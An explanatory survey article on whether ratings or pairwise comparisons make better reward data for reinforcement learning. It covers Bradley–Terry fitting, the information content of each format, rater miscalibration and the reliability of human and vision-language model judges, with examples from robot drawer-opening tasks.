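# Ratings or Pairwise Preferences as Reward Data, and How Scale, Imbalance and Noise in Ratings Are Handled

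## How does a rating or a comparison become a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a record of the states and actions the agent went through, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards. Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return, so the behavior the agent learns depends on the reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action.

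Programmers usually write the reward function by hand, which takes little work for a game with a score but is harder for household tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The programmer would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how. Sometimes the robot also lacks the necessary sensors. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) notes that a usable reward may require equipment such as accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring.

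A reward function can also be easy to compute and wrong. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on the benchmark's own reward function, and the walker reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Using 200 human judgements of which of two clips was better, they trained one that used both legs. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder case, in a task where a robot arm sweeps a cube into a hole. The benchmark's reward includes a term for grasping the cube, although pushing it is enough. Agents that learned from a large model's judgements of the goal did better than agents that learned from judgements computed with the benchmark's reward, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the grasping term is the reason.

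People can often recognise the behaviour they want even when they cannot write a rule for it, so researchers fit reward functions to judgements. The teacher, which supplies these judgements, is either a person or a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text as input and outputs text. The teacher can give a rating, which scores one item on a fixed scale such as bad, ok, good, or a pairwise preference, which identifies the better of two items.

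### The reward-learning loop

Agents may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a teacher to reward by hand. Instead, a reward model, usually a neural network, assigns a numerical reward to any behaviour, including behaviour the teacher never saw. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the teachers judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

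Training then goes round a loop. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, ran it on a simulated robot arm with a VLM as the teacher:

1. The agent acts under its current policy. The program stores every transition (state, action, next state) in a memory, the replay buffer, together with the reward that the current reward model gives.
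2. Every 5,000 steps the program draws 50 segments at random from the buffer and the teacher judges them. Over a million steps this makes 200 sessions and 10,000 judgements.
3. The program fits the reward model to the judgements collected so far.
4. The program goes back through the whole buffer and replaces each stored reward with the one that the updated model gives. This is relabelling.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on the relabelled data, and the agent acts again.

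Replacing ratings with comparisons changes what the teacher sees and the formula for fitting the reward model, but the rest of the loop stays the same. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the loop into trajectory collection, preference elicitation, reward inference and policy optimisation. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still uses this loop, including relabelling, with rankings of whole groups of images as well as pairwise comparisons.

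Relabelling matters because the reward model keeps changing. Without it, the buffer would hold rewards from many versions of the model, and the same transition might have a reward of 0.1 from an early version and 0.8 from a later one. Lee and colleagues found that relabelling considerably improved performance on a four-legged walking task. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by choosing algorithms that learn mainly from fresh experience, but these need much more of it.

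People also have to keep judging the agent's behaviour during training. As the policy changes, the agent reaches situations that the early judgements did not cover, and the reward model's predictions there are unreliable. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, the agent that played Pong, a simple table-tennis video game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

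### One drawer, judged both ways

Wang et al. and Luu et al. both trained a simulated arm to open a drawer, with a VLM as the teacher. Each segment was a single image, from which they removed the robot so that the drawer stood out. For example, an image might show the drawer slightly open.

Luu and colleagues first asked the VLM, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to analyse the picture in light of the task. They then gave the analysis back to the model and asked it to rate the picture Bad, Average or Good. Gemini described the task as partially completed and rated the picture Average. It rated a closed drawer Bad and an open one Good. The ratings are numbered from 0, so the Average picture is stored in the dataset as (image, 1).

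To get a comparison, Wang and colleagues showed the VLM two images, asked what each contained and whether they differed with respect to the goal, and then asked which image achieved the goal better. The VLM could answer 0 for the first image, 1 for the second, or −1 for no difference or no clear answer, and the program discarded every pair labeled −1. If the goal is to open a drawer, an image of a slightly open drawer should win against one of a closed drawer and lose to one of a fully open drawer. The dataset stores each remaining comparison as (first image, second image, winner), which doesn't record that the slightly open drawer is only partway to the goal.

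An obvious way to turn a rating into a reward is to train the reward model to predict the rating, with squared error as the loss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical method when people have scored a language model's answers on an absolute scale. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead fits the probability of each possible rating. A comparison has no target number, so the reward model needs a rule that links its scores to the teacher's choice.

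### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write R(A) for the return that the reward model predicts for segment A. The probability that the teacher prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))].

The second form is the logistic function of the difference between the two returns. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

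Fitting the model means making the teacher's actual choices probable. For each pair the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the teacher's choice, which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes:

loss = −[μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A)].

If the teacher chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If the teacher declared a tie, both are one half, and the loss is lowest when the two returns are equal.

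Suppose the reward model gives the slightly open drawer a return of 1.5 and the closed drawer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the slightly open drawer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the teacher does prefer it, and about 1.31 if the teacher picks the closed drawer. A less expected answer corrects the model more strongly. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is 0.27 in size when the teacher agrees with the model and 0.73 when the teacher disagrees. If the difference were already 3, the slope for an agreeing answer would be only 0.05, so the model learns very little when the teacher confirms a confident prediction.

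Adding 100 to both returns raises them to 101.5 and 100.5, but the difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73 and the loss does not change. More generally, adding a constant c to the reward at every step of a k-step segment adds kc to its return, and if all the segments are equally long, this cancels in every pair. Two reward models can therefore fit the comparisons equally well even if one gives low scores to everything the agent has done and the other gives high scores. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because each one gives information only about the difference between two returns.

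Christiano and colleagues note that their learning problem does not determine the zero point of the reward scale. They rescale the model's output to a mean of zero before training the agent on it, but this mean is a convention that does not depend on the teacher's answers. Liu and colleagues also note that the zero point is undetermined in reward models for language models. Comparisons alone therefore cannot establish that anything is good. An experimenter can address this by including a clip of known quality among the pairs, but the knowledge that the clip is good has to come from outside the comparisons.

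### Order and amount

Ordinal information is about order, such as which runner came first and which came second. Cardinal information is about amounts, such as the seconds between them. A single comparison is purely ordinal. A teacher who prefers a slightly open drawer to a closed one gives the same answer as a teacher who prefers a fully open drawer to a closed one.

Yet the fitted reward model returns numbers with definite gaps between them. The size of these gaps depends partly on how inconsistent the answers are. If the slightly open drawer wins 73 of 100 comparisons with the closed one, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 1; if it wins 88, the difference is about 2. In effect, the Bradley–Terry model treats more consistent answers as evidence of a larger difference. If the slightly open drawer wins all 100, no finite difference fits best, because the loss keeps falling as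 the gap grows. Only the limits of the network or the end of training stop that growth.

Comparisons between segments can also provide information about the relative sizes of rewards, because a segment's score is the sum of its step rewards. Suppose an idle step has zero reward. If a rater prefers one full success plus one idle step to two half-successes, that implies a full success has a higher reward than two half-successes combined.

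How far these amounts can be trusted depends on whether errors become rarer as the gap widens. Wang and colleagues tested this with their VLM teachers. On all seven tasks, the teachers generally gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones as the images differed more in task progress. For human teachers, Christiano and colleagues thought the plain formula was too optimistic about easy pairs, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed a 10% chance of a random reply, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95.

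A five-step rating scale is formally only ordered, even when its marks are written as numbers. White and colleagues number the marks "very bad", "bad", "ok", "good" and "very good" from 0 to 4, but numbering them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 would preserve everything the teacher expressed. Averaging the marks or fitting them by squared error therefore adds an assumption that the step from "very bad" to "bad" is the same size as the step from "good" to "very good". White and colleagues avoid this assumption when they fit the reward. They estimate the boundaries between marks from the data, so the marks can cover intervals of unequal width.

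A rating still measures a segment against a standard, which a ranking alone does not. For a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Luu and colleagues defined Good in the prompt as "The task is completed". Two segments rated Good are ranked equally and, if the teacher is right, both show a completed task. A tie in a pairwise comparison could mean that both segments show a completed task or that neither does.

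### A short history

The early systems used something close to ratings. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watched the agent and evaluated it in real time. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) explains that people react late, so TAMER estimated the likely delay to match the feedback with the behaviour that prompted it. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the feedback on an action in a state was −1, 0 or 1; a regression model learned to predict it, and the agent took the action with the highest predicted feedback. Lee and colleagues instead describe the feedback as unbounded real numbers. They thought the approach was hard to scale because people cannot reliably put a value on a piece of behaviour.

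Several groups tried learning from preferences on small problems in the early 2010s. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used preferences to train deep neural networks, asking people to compare clips one to two seconds long. They chose comparisons mainly because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons within an hour, though nobody had a reward function for that behaviour. Lee and colleagues added relabelling in 2021, which made better use of each answer.

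In 2023 White and colleagues returned to ratings, using discrete marks for whole segments. They objected that a person comparing two poor segments can say which is better but not that both are bad. In 2024 Wang and colleagues replaced the human with Gemini Pro on most of their tasks and with GPT-4V on cloth folding, both now several generations old. They asked for comparisons because they expected raw scores from such models to be noisy and inconsistent. A year later Luu and colleagues asked for ratings on the same drawer task. They argued that a single preference carries little information, and that a vision-language model that has to choose between two equally bad trajectories will often report a difference that isn't there.

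## Which carries more usable information, a rating or a comparison?

Luu and colleagues' argument that a single preference carries little information depends partly on how many answers are possible. Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* defines one bit, the unit of information, as the amount needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, so a comparison with two possible answers carries at most 1 bit. A rating on a scale with n classes carries at most log₂ n bits, which is 1.58 for three classes, 2.32 for five and 6.66 for a scale from 0 to 100.

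The longest scales can carry more information than people are likely to supply, though. Miller uses the term channel capacity for the greatest amount of information an observer can give by judging one stimulus at a time. Listeners never confused tones when they had only two or three to identify, but they often made mistakes with five or more. A teacher who marks segments from 0 to 100 is unlikely to supply anything near the scale's maximum of 6.66 bits.

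### The entropy of the marks

Even a three-class scale reaches 1.58 bits only if the teacher uses all three marks equally often. The average information in a mark cannot exceed the entropy of the marks, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of segments in rating class i. Early in training most behaviour is poor, so suppose a teacher marks 90% of segments bad, 8% ok and 2% good. Then

H = 0.90 × 0.152 + 0.08 × 3.644 + 0.02 × 5.644 ≈ 0.54 bits,

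about a third of the balanced figure and about half of what a comparison could carry. The second number in each product is the information in that mark. One more "bad" is worth 0.15 bits, because it was nearly certain beforehand, while a "good" is worth 5.64.

The same skew also makes comparisons less informative. If a program draws two segments at random from this pool, both belong to the same class 82% of the time. A teacher who has to choose between them may be making a 50/50 guess, which has an entropy of 1 bit but reveals nothing about the segments. The entropy of an answer is therefore only an upper limit on the information it carries, and this applies to ratings too. Suppose either segment is equally likely to be the better one and the teacher errs with probability e. The answer then carries 1 − H(e) bits about which is better, where H(e) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities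 e and 1 − e. This comes to 0.67 bits at an error rate of 6%, 0.28 at 20% and only 0.03 at 40%.

A teacher who may declare a tie does not have to choose at random between two segments of the same class. If the teacher declares a tie for every such pair, each answer has an entropy of 0.87 bits. That is more than the 0.54 bits of one rating, but the teacher has to look at two segments, and rating both would give 1.08 bits.

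Ratings also imply an order for many pairs that the teacher never saw side by side. A set of 100 rated segments contains 4,950 pairs. If the marks split 34/33/33, the marks differ in 3,333 of those pairs. If they split 90/8/2, the number falls to 720 + 180 + 16 = 916, and each of these pairs includes at least one of the ten segments that the teacher did not mark bad.

The 916 pairs all derive from the same 100 ratings, so they shouldn't be counted as 916 separate pieces of evidence. If one of the two segments marked good is really bad, 98 pairs are wrong, because that segment wrongly beats the 90 bad ones and the 8 ok ones. Some pairs also follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so that third pair adds nothing. The 100 skewed ratings hold at most 54 bits, however many pairs a program derives from them. Direct comparisons have a limit too. Ranking 100 distinct segments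 from best to worst takes about 525 bits, so even all 4,950 possible comparisons, made without error, could not carry more than that about the ranking.

Bits also measure only how much an answer narrows the possibilities, not whether it helps with the decision at hand. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons of responses can systematically find the language model people like best. Suppose one model fixes a factual error on one prompt and another improves the style on a different prompt. Comparisons within each prompt show that both changes are improvements, but not which matters more. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected 25,000 cardinal judgements by asking people how much they would pay for a better response. The same problem can arise when an agent must accept a small loss on one part of a task to gain on another.

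### Can one simply turn ratings into comparisons?

Sorting a set of ratings produces comparisons but discards the levels, so comparisons derived this way can't carry more information than the ratings. The data processing inequality makes this precise. Let X be the true qualities, Y the ratings and Z anything computed from Y without another look at X. Then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. If Z is a list of comparisons, no method that starts from Z can do better than the best method that starts from Y. This doesn't show that ratings are at least as good as comparisons collected separately, because those involve another look at X.

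The inequality is a theorem, but it applies only to comparisons computed from ratings. A person may compare two segments directly, without forming a rating of either. The comparison is then a separate measurement, and its errors may be smaller than those in ratings.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to a rating or a comparison version. In the rating version, workers typed a number, such as the distance in miles between two cities. In the comparison version, they chose, for example, which of two pairs of cities was farther apart. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons by ordering each worker's answers to consecutive questions. For the five tasks with known answers, the error is the share of wrong orderings, with a tie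 counting as half an error. The other two tasks, on taglines and search results, had no true answers, so their "error" is the share of answers on which workers disagreed.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) report several different figures for the same seven tasks in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. The table gives both sets of errors but only the later times, which are medians for a whole task.

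| Task | Error in 2014, comparison / rating | Error in 2015, comparison / rating | Time in 2015, comparison / rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in text | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
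| Taglines for a product | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

The most striking result in 2014 was for city distances, with 17% error by comparison and 46% by rating. A year later the figures were 17% and 20%, and the 2016 journal version keeps the smaller gap. On the later figures, comparisons still have the lower error in six of seven tasks, with ratings slightly ahead for taglines. The advantage is large for circles and piano notes, where people judge something they can see or hear, but only two to four percentage points in the other four tasks where comparisons do better. These results are enough to reject the claim that direct comparisons can never beat ratings, but they don't show that comparisons are much more accurate in general. The test also measures only order, which favours comparisons, because converting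 ratings to comparisons discards any information the ratings held about amounts.

The times also need careful interpretation, because the comparison version grouped the same questions into pairs. If each question appeared in one pair, workers gave half as many answers in roughly half the time, so a single comparison took about as long as a single rating.

### How much less noise does a comparison need?

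A comparison can have less error per answer than a rating and still give worse estimates, because it returns one of two answers instead of a number. Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off in a simple model with d items, each of unknown quality. A rating equals the item's quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the difference between two items' qualities and returns the sign of the result. This is the Thurstone model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. The teacher gives n judgements, spread evenly over the items or over the pairs. The error is the average squared difference per item between estimated and true quality, for the best estimation method in the worst case.

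For ratings the answer is easy. Each item gets n/d ratings, and their average has a squared error of

σ_c² × d/n.

For comparisons the researchers could only prove limits. The error lies between

0.0008 κ × σ² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ² × d/n.

The factor κ is Φ(2B/σ) × [1 − Φ(2B/σ)], where B is the largest size a quality can have and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Both errors are proportional to d/n, the number of items divided by the number of judgements. Once the sample is large enough for the theorem to apply, the better format therefore stays better as the dataset grows. Which format is better depends only on how noisy each kind of judgement is and on the range of the items' qualities.

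The constants are too far apart to settle that choice, however. If B = 1 and σ = 1, κ is about 0.022, and the multiplier for comparisons could be anything from 0.00002 to about 10,000, while the multiplier for ratings is exactly 1. The theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if the noise in ratings has more than 100 times the standard deviation of the noise in comparisons, and that ratings are better only if that ratio is below about 0.005. Nearly every realistic case lies in between. The limits are tightest when the qualities differ very little relative to the noise, and even then the multiplier for comparisons could be anything from 0.0002 to 80.

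The 2015 paper is more precise about how the error grows, but it doesn't specify the constants or settle the exact boundary. Its simulations are more informative here. With B = 1, σ = 1 and a good choice of pairs, Shah and colleagues found multipliers between 0 and 9. If those values carried over to a real task, comparisons would do better once the noise in ratings had about three times the standard deviation of the noise in comparisons. The Mechanical Turk data do not establish a gap of that size. Subtracting one rating from another combines their errors and gives a noise of √2 σ_c, and in the 2016 journal version they conclude from the experiments only that σ is below this value.

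They also pooled answers from five randomly chosen workers in each version, repeating this 100 times. For spelling mistakes, the squared error was about equal, at 0.358 from comparisons and 0.350 from ratings. For piano notes it was 0.444 from comparisons and 0.508 from ratings, and for city distances 0.168 and 0.330. Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks. The result for distances is odd, because on the revised figures individual ratings ordered the cities almost as well as comparisons did. This may be because workers differed in their sense of how long a mile is. Such a difference doesn't affect the order of one worker's answers, but it remains when numbers from five workers are pooled.

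Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few ratings and a few comparisons on items whose true quality is known, measuring the noise in each, and choosing between them on that basis. The error in comparisons also depends on which pairs the teacher compares. If the teacher compares each item only with its neighbour in a chain, errors add up along the chain, and the total error grows at least as fast as d³/n. It grows as d²/n if the teacher compares all pairs equally often, or compares every item with one common reference item. The error is as bad as a chain's when only one compared pair links two large groups of items. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later raised the lower limits on the error and proved one direction of a conjecture by Shah and colleagues about how the choice of pairs affects it.

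All of this is only a rough guide for learned rewards, because the theorem treats each item's quality as a separate unknown, while a reward model uses what it learns from one segment to score similar ones.

### Raters who use the scale differently

The Thurstone calculation also assumes that all raters share one scale, and in practice they don't. One rater may mark every segment higher than a colleague would, which is a shift. Another may use the ends of the scale more than a colleague who keeps to the middle, which is a stretch. If x is the true quality, the mark is a·x + b, where a is the stretch and b is the shift. A rater's scale can also drift. A teacher who has watched an hour of failures may call a half-open drawer good, but call the same result ok once the agent has learned to open the drawer fully.

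A single comparison cancels shift and stretch. If a rater's marks always rise with quality, the better segment gets the higher mark whatever a and b are, even if the distortion is irregular. Drift also cancels if the rater judges both segments at the same time. Ratings can instead be corrected afterwards, for example by subtracting each rater's average mark, but this works badly if raters saw different material. If one person rated early training and another rated late training, the subtraction removes the agent's progress along with the raters' bias. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, a program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful".

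Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured how differently experts use a rating scale. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as brush technique, then compared pairs of the same paintings after two days' rest. Before rating, each expert studied reference paintings for the levels of the scale, and could go back to them at any time. Even so, the experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of an expert's ratings that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

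To compare agreement fairly, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons on the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly and on 28.7% when the order came from their ratings. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Direct comparison improved agreement, but the experts still disagreed a good deal about the same pairs of paintings, and differences in how they shift or stretch a rating scale cannot explain that disagreement.

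Part of what remains is inconsistency. When experts saw the same pair again, their answers matched the first ones 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the expert. Between 0.1% and 4.5% of triples were circular or otherwise out of order. Near-ties are another part. Depending on the expert, 0% to 26% of pairs were called ties, so people also differ in how large a difference has to be before they report it. Comparisons with a tie option therefore have a small calibration problem of their own. Experts who declared more ties also agreed less with the group.

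How consistently raters answer also affects the fitted reward. The Bradley–Terry model estimates a larger gap in quality when answers are more consistent, so a careful rater and a careless one will produce different estimates even if they have the same opinions about quality. Pooling their comparisons mixes these two estimates.

Comparisons also took 108 of the roughly 115 hours that the experts worked, because there were so many pairs. Each expert spent about half an hour on ratings and seven hours on comparisons. A ranking based on one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking based on the whole panel's comparisons. A ranking based on one expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking based on the whole panel's ratings, but with three experts' ratings, which took about an hour and a half in total, the correlation was 0.91. The two methods were measured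 against different panel rankings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that ratings from several people can be the better use of a fixed number of hours.

Studies differ on how large the advantage of comparisons is. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks. A language model had written the answers at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers who compared two answers favoured the better one 67% of the time. When lawyers scored answers against a list of criteria, the scores favoured the better one only 54% of the time. By the formula above, this is roughly 0.08 bits per judgement for comparisons and 0.005 for scores. This difference helps explain why, after pooling, the rankings had an average correlation with the intended order of 0.91 for comparisons but 0.15 for scores. The comparisons took less than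 half the time, and the pattern also held for language models acting as graders. However, the scores were summed over a checklist rather than given as one overall mark, so the result may reflect the checklists more than ratings in general.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that in a small study with eight participants, agreement was higher for comparisons than for ratings, but comparisons saved no significant time, since each one means reading twice as much text. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five people judged the beauty of abstract paintings, taking 13.9 seconds for a comparison and 25.3 for a rating. Agreement was higher with comparisons for some raters and lower for others.

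Translation is the main counterexample. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared five-point ratings of machine translations with preferences between two translations. The two were about equally reliable, but a model learned more easily from the ratings, which also worked better for reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports agreement after filtering as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for preferences, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the ratings were filtered by removing inconsistent raters, and the preferences by removing translations on which raters varied widely. Because the answer formats also differed, the gap between the two figures is weaker evidence than the finding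 about learning.

### Beating a ranking with uncalibrated ratings

Wang and Shah show that keeping only the order of each rater's marks wastes information, even when nothing is known about how raters use their scales. In their simplest case, there are two items and two raters, and each rater marks one item, assigned at random. Each rater's scale may be distorted in any way, as long as better items get higher marks. Neither rater has seen both items, so a method that relies on rankings can only guess at random which is better.

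Choosing the item with the higher rating is not reliably better than flipping a coin. Suppose qualities lie between 0 and 1, a strict rater reports them truthfully, and a lenient rater adds 1. The lenient rater's item always gets the higher rating, so the rule is right only when that rater happens to have the better item, which is half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule can beat a coin flip for all possible scales. Even with many raters per item, choosing by the mean or median rating does not guarantee an improvement.

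A randomised rule does. It picks the item with the higher mark with probability

[1 + w(gap)] / 2,

where the gap is the difference between the two marks and w is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, such as w(t) = t/(1 + t). The larger the gap, the more the rule trusts the marks.

For example, suppose segment A has quality 0.8 and segment B has quality 0.3, with the same two raters. If the strict rater marks A and the lenient rater marks B, the marks are 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B. B's mark is higher by 0.5, so the rule picks A with probability 1/3. If the raters are swapped, the marks are 1.8 for A and 0.3 for B. A's mark is higher by 1.5, so the rule picks A with probability 0.8. Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule correctly picks A 57% of the time.

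In the general case, let D₁ be A's mark minus B's mark under one assignment, and let D₂ be the same difference under the other. The sum D₁ + D₂ adds each rater's mark for A and subtracts the same rater's mark for B, so if A is better, the sum is positive whatever the two scales look like. Then either both differences are positive, or one is negative and smaller in magnitude than the positive one. In the second case, since w rises with the size of the difference, the rule gains more from the positive difference than it loses from the negative one.

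Wang and Shah extend this to ranking many items when each rater marks one random pair. Their method starts from an order that agrees with every rater's ranking. Where the rankings don't settle the order of two neighbouring items, it uses the marks from different raters as just described. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, the method recovers the full order more often than any method that uses rankings alone.

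The result is stronger in principle than as a practical method. The improvement over a coin toss is guaranteed but can be tiny, and it depends on assigning items to raters at random. Each rater's marks must also follow that rater's own order, which Wang and Shah do not expect of hurried crowd workers. On a coarse scale, at least one rater must be someone who would give the two items different marks. When raters are well calibrated, the randomised rule does worse than simply choosing the higher mark. In one simulation, the randomised rule cut the coin's error by about 9% when one rater was biased and by about 25% when both were accurate. Choosing the higher mark would have been no better than the coin with the biased rater, but right every time with accurate raters.

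### When no set of scores fits the comparisons

A comparison removes differences in how raters use a scale, but the Bradley–Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores, assumes that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If they also prefer B to C 80% of the time, the model implies odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or about 94%. But people may well prefer A to C only 80% of the time, in which case no set of scores reproduces all three percentages.

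Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the usual training in such cases produces the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. The closest model is the one with the lowest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average is taken over pairs, and pairs that the teacher compared more often count for more.

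The learned reward therefore depends on which pairs the program happened to show. In the example with 80% for every pair, the same preferences give a reward gap between A and B of about 1.39 when training mainly uses A–B and B–C, about 0.97 when all three pairs are equally common, and about 0.69 when nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. If the preferences run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, each at 80%, then equal numbers of comparisons give three identical scores, and the reward model predicts 50% for every pair instead of 80%.

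More data does not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on artificial preferences that fitted Bradley–Terry and on versions altered so that they did not. The best-fitting scores were the same in both cases, and after 131,072 comparisons the learned scores were close to them. The predicted choice probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the preferences did not fit Bradley–Terry, compared with 2.8 points when they did.

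Even when the assumption holds, the number of comparisons needed for training depends on the data's margins and connectivity. A margin is the gap between the true scores of two items. When it is small, a small error in the learned scores can reverse the order of the two items. Connectivity is how well the compared pairs link the items that matter later, much like the choice of pairs in the work of Shah and colleagues. Pukdee and colleagues checked both properties on public datasets of preferences between written responses. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset and tested every model on UltraFeedback. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which has large margins but low connectivity to the test data, predicted 74.0% of the test preferences correctly. The model trained on SHP, which has smaller margins but the highest connectivity, reached 78.4%. The model trained on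 UltraFeedback's own training data, which has the largest margins and fairly high connectivity, reached 82.2%.

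## Do large models judge more reliably one at a time or in pairs?

In most studies of human judges, comparisons were more consistent than ratings, partly because people use rating scales differently. Such differences matter less when a large model gives the ratings, because if one model rates every segment with the same prompt, there is only one rater. But a single model's ratings can still be inconsistent. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested VLMs that score robot trajectories, and found that the score for the same trajectory can change when the researchers reword the instruction. On the benchmark's measure of this instability, where lower is better, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.16, GPT-5.1 scored 0.30 and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. The more stable models also tended to order trajectories better. Sonnet 4.6 gave the higher score to the trajectory with more progress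 in 71% of pairs, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 61%.

A model judge can be called reliable because it agrees with people, gives the same answer when asked again, keeps its choice when the two items swap places, or ignores irrelevant features. A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable but changes its choice whenever the items swap places. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 pairwise judgements from 21 language models. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own answers with a reliability above 0.95, yet the share of wins for the first position was 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from one half.

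### Agreement with people

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence in favour of comparisons for judging robot behaviour. Its judges either rated a robot's progress in one video from 1 to 5 or chose between two videos of the same task. For a group of four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-32B), the comparisons matched human experts' rankings better than the ratings did.

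In a further check on 1,000 randomly chosen test items with human preference ratings, every model's rank correlation with people was higher for comparisons than for marks. RoboReward-4B, a small model that other researchers had trained only to give marks, had a correlation of 0.38 for marks and 0.49 for comparisons. The 4-billion-parameter model that Wang, Zhan and colleagues trained on both formats reached 0.42 and 0.55. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction because the answer formats differ, with five possible marks but only win, lose or tie for comparisons.

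Pairwise judging has this advantage partly because two outputs can get similar marks even when one is clearly preferable. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two edited images that both follow the instruction and get high marks, although one blends the edit into the scene more realistically. A judge that sees only one image at a time has no particular reason to take the blending into account.

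Pairwise comparison isn't always more reliable. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converted models' marks for individual replies into comparisons, and found that these and direct comparisons of the same pairs did not differ significantly in agreement with people. Many models gave every reply the same mark, which made every pair a tie and reduced their agreement to zero. When a model did vary its marks, they could agree with people more closely than its direct comparisons did. For Qwen 2.5 72B's judgments of coherence, agreement was 0.353 from marks and 0.245 from direct comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance.

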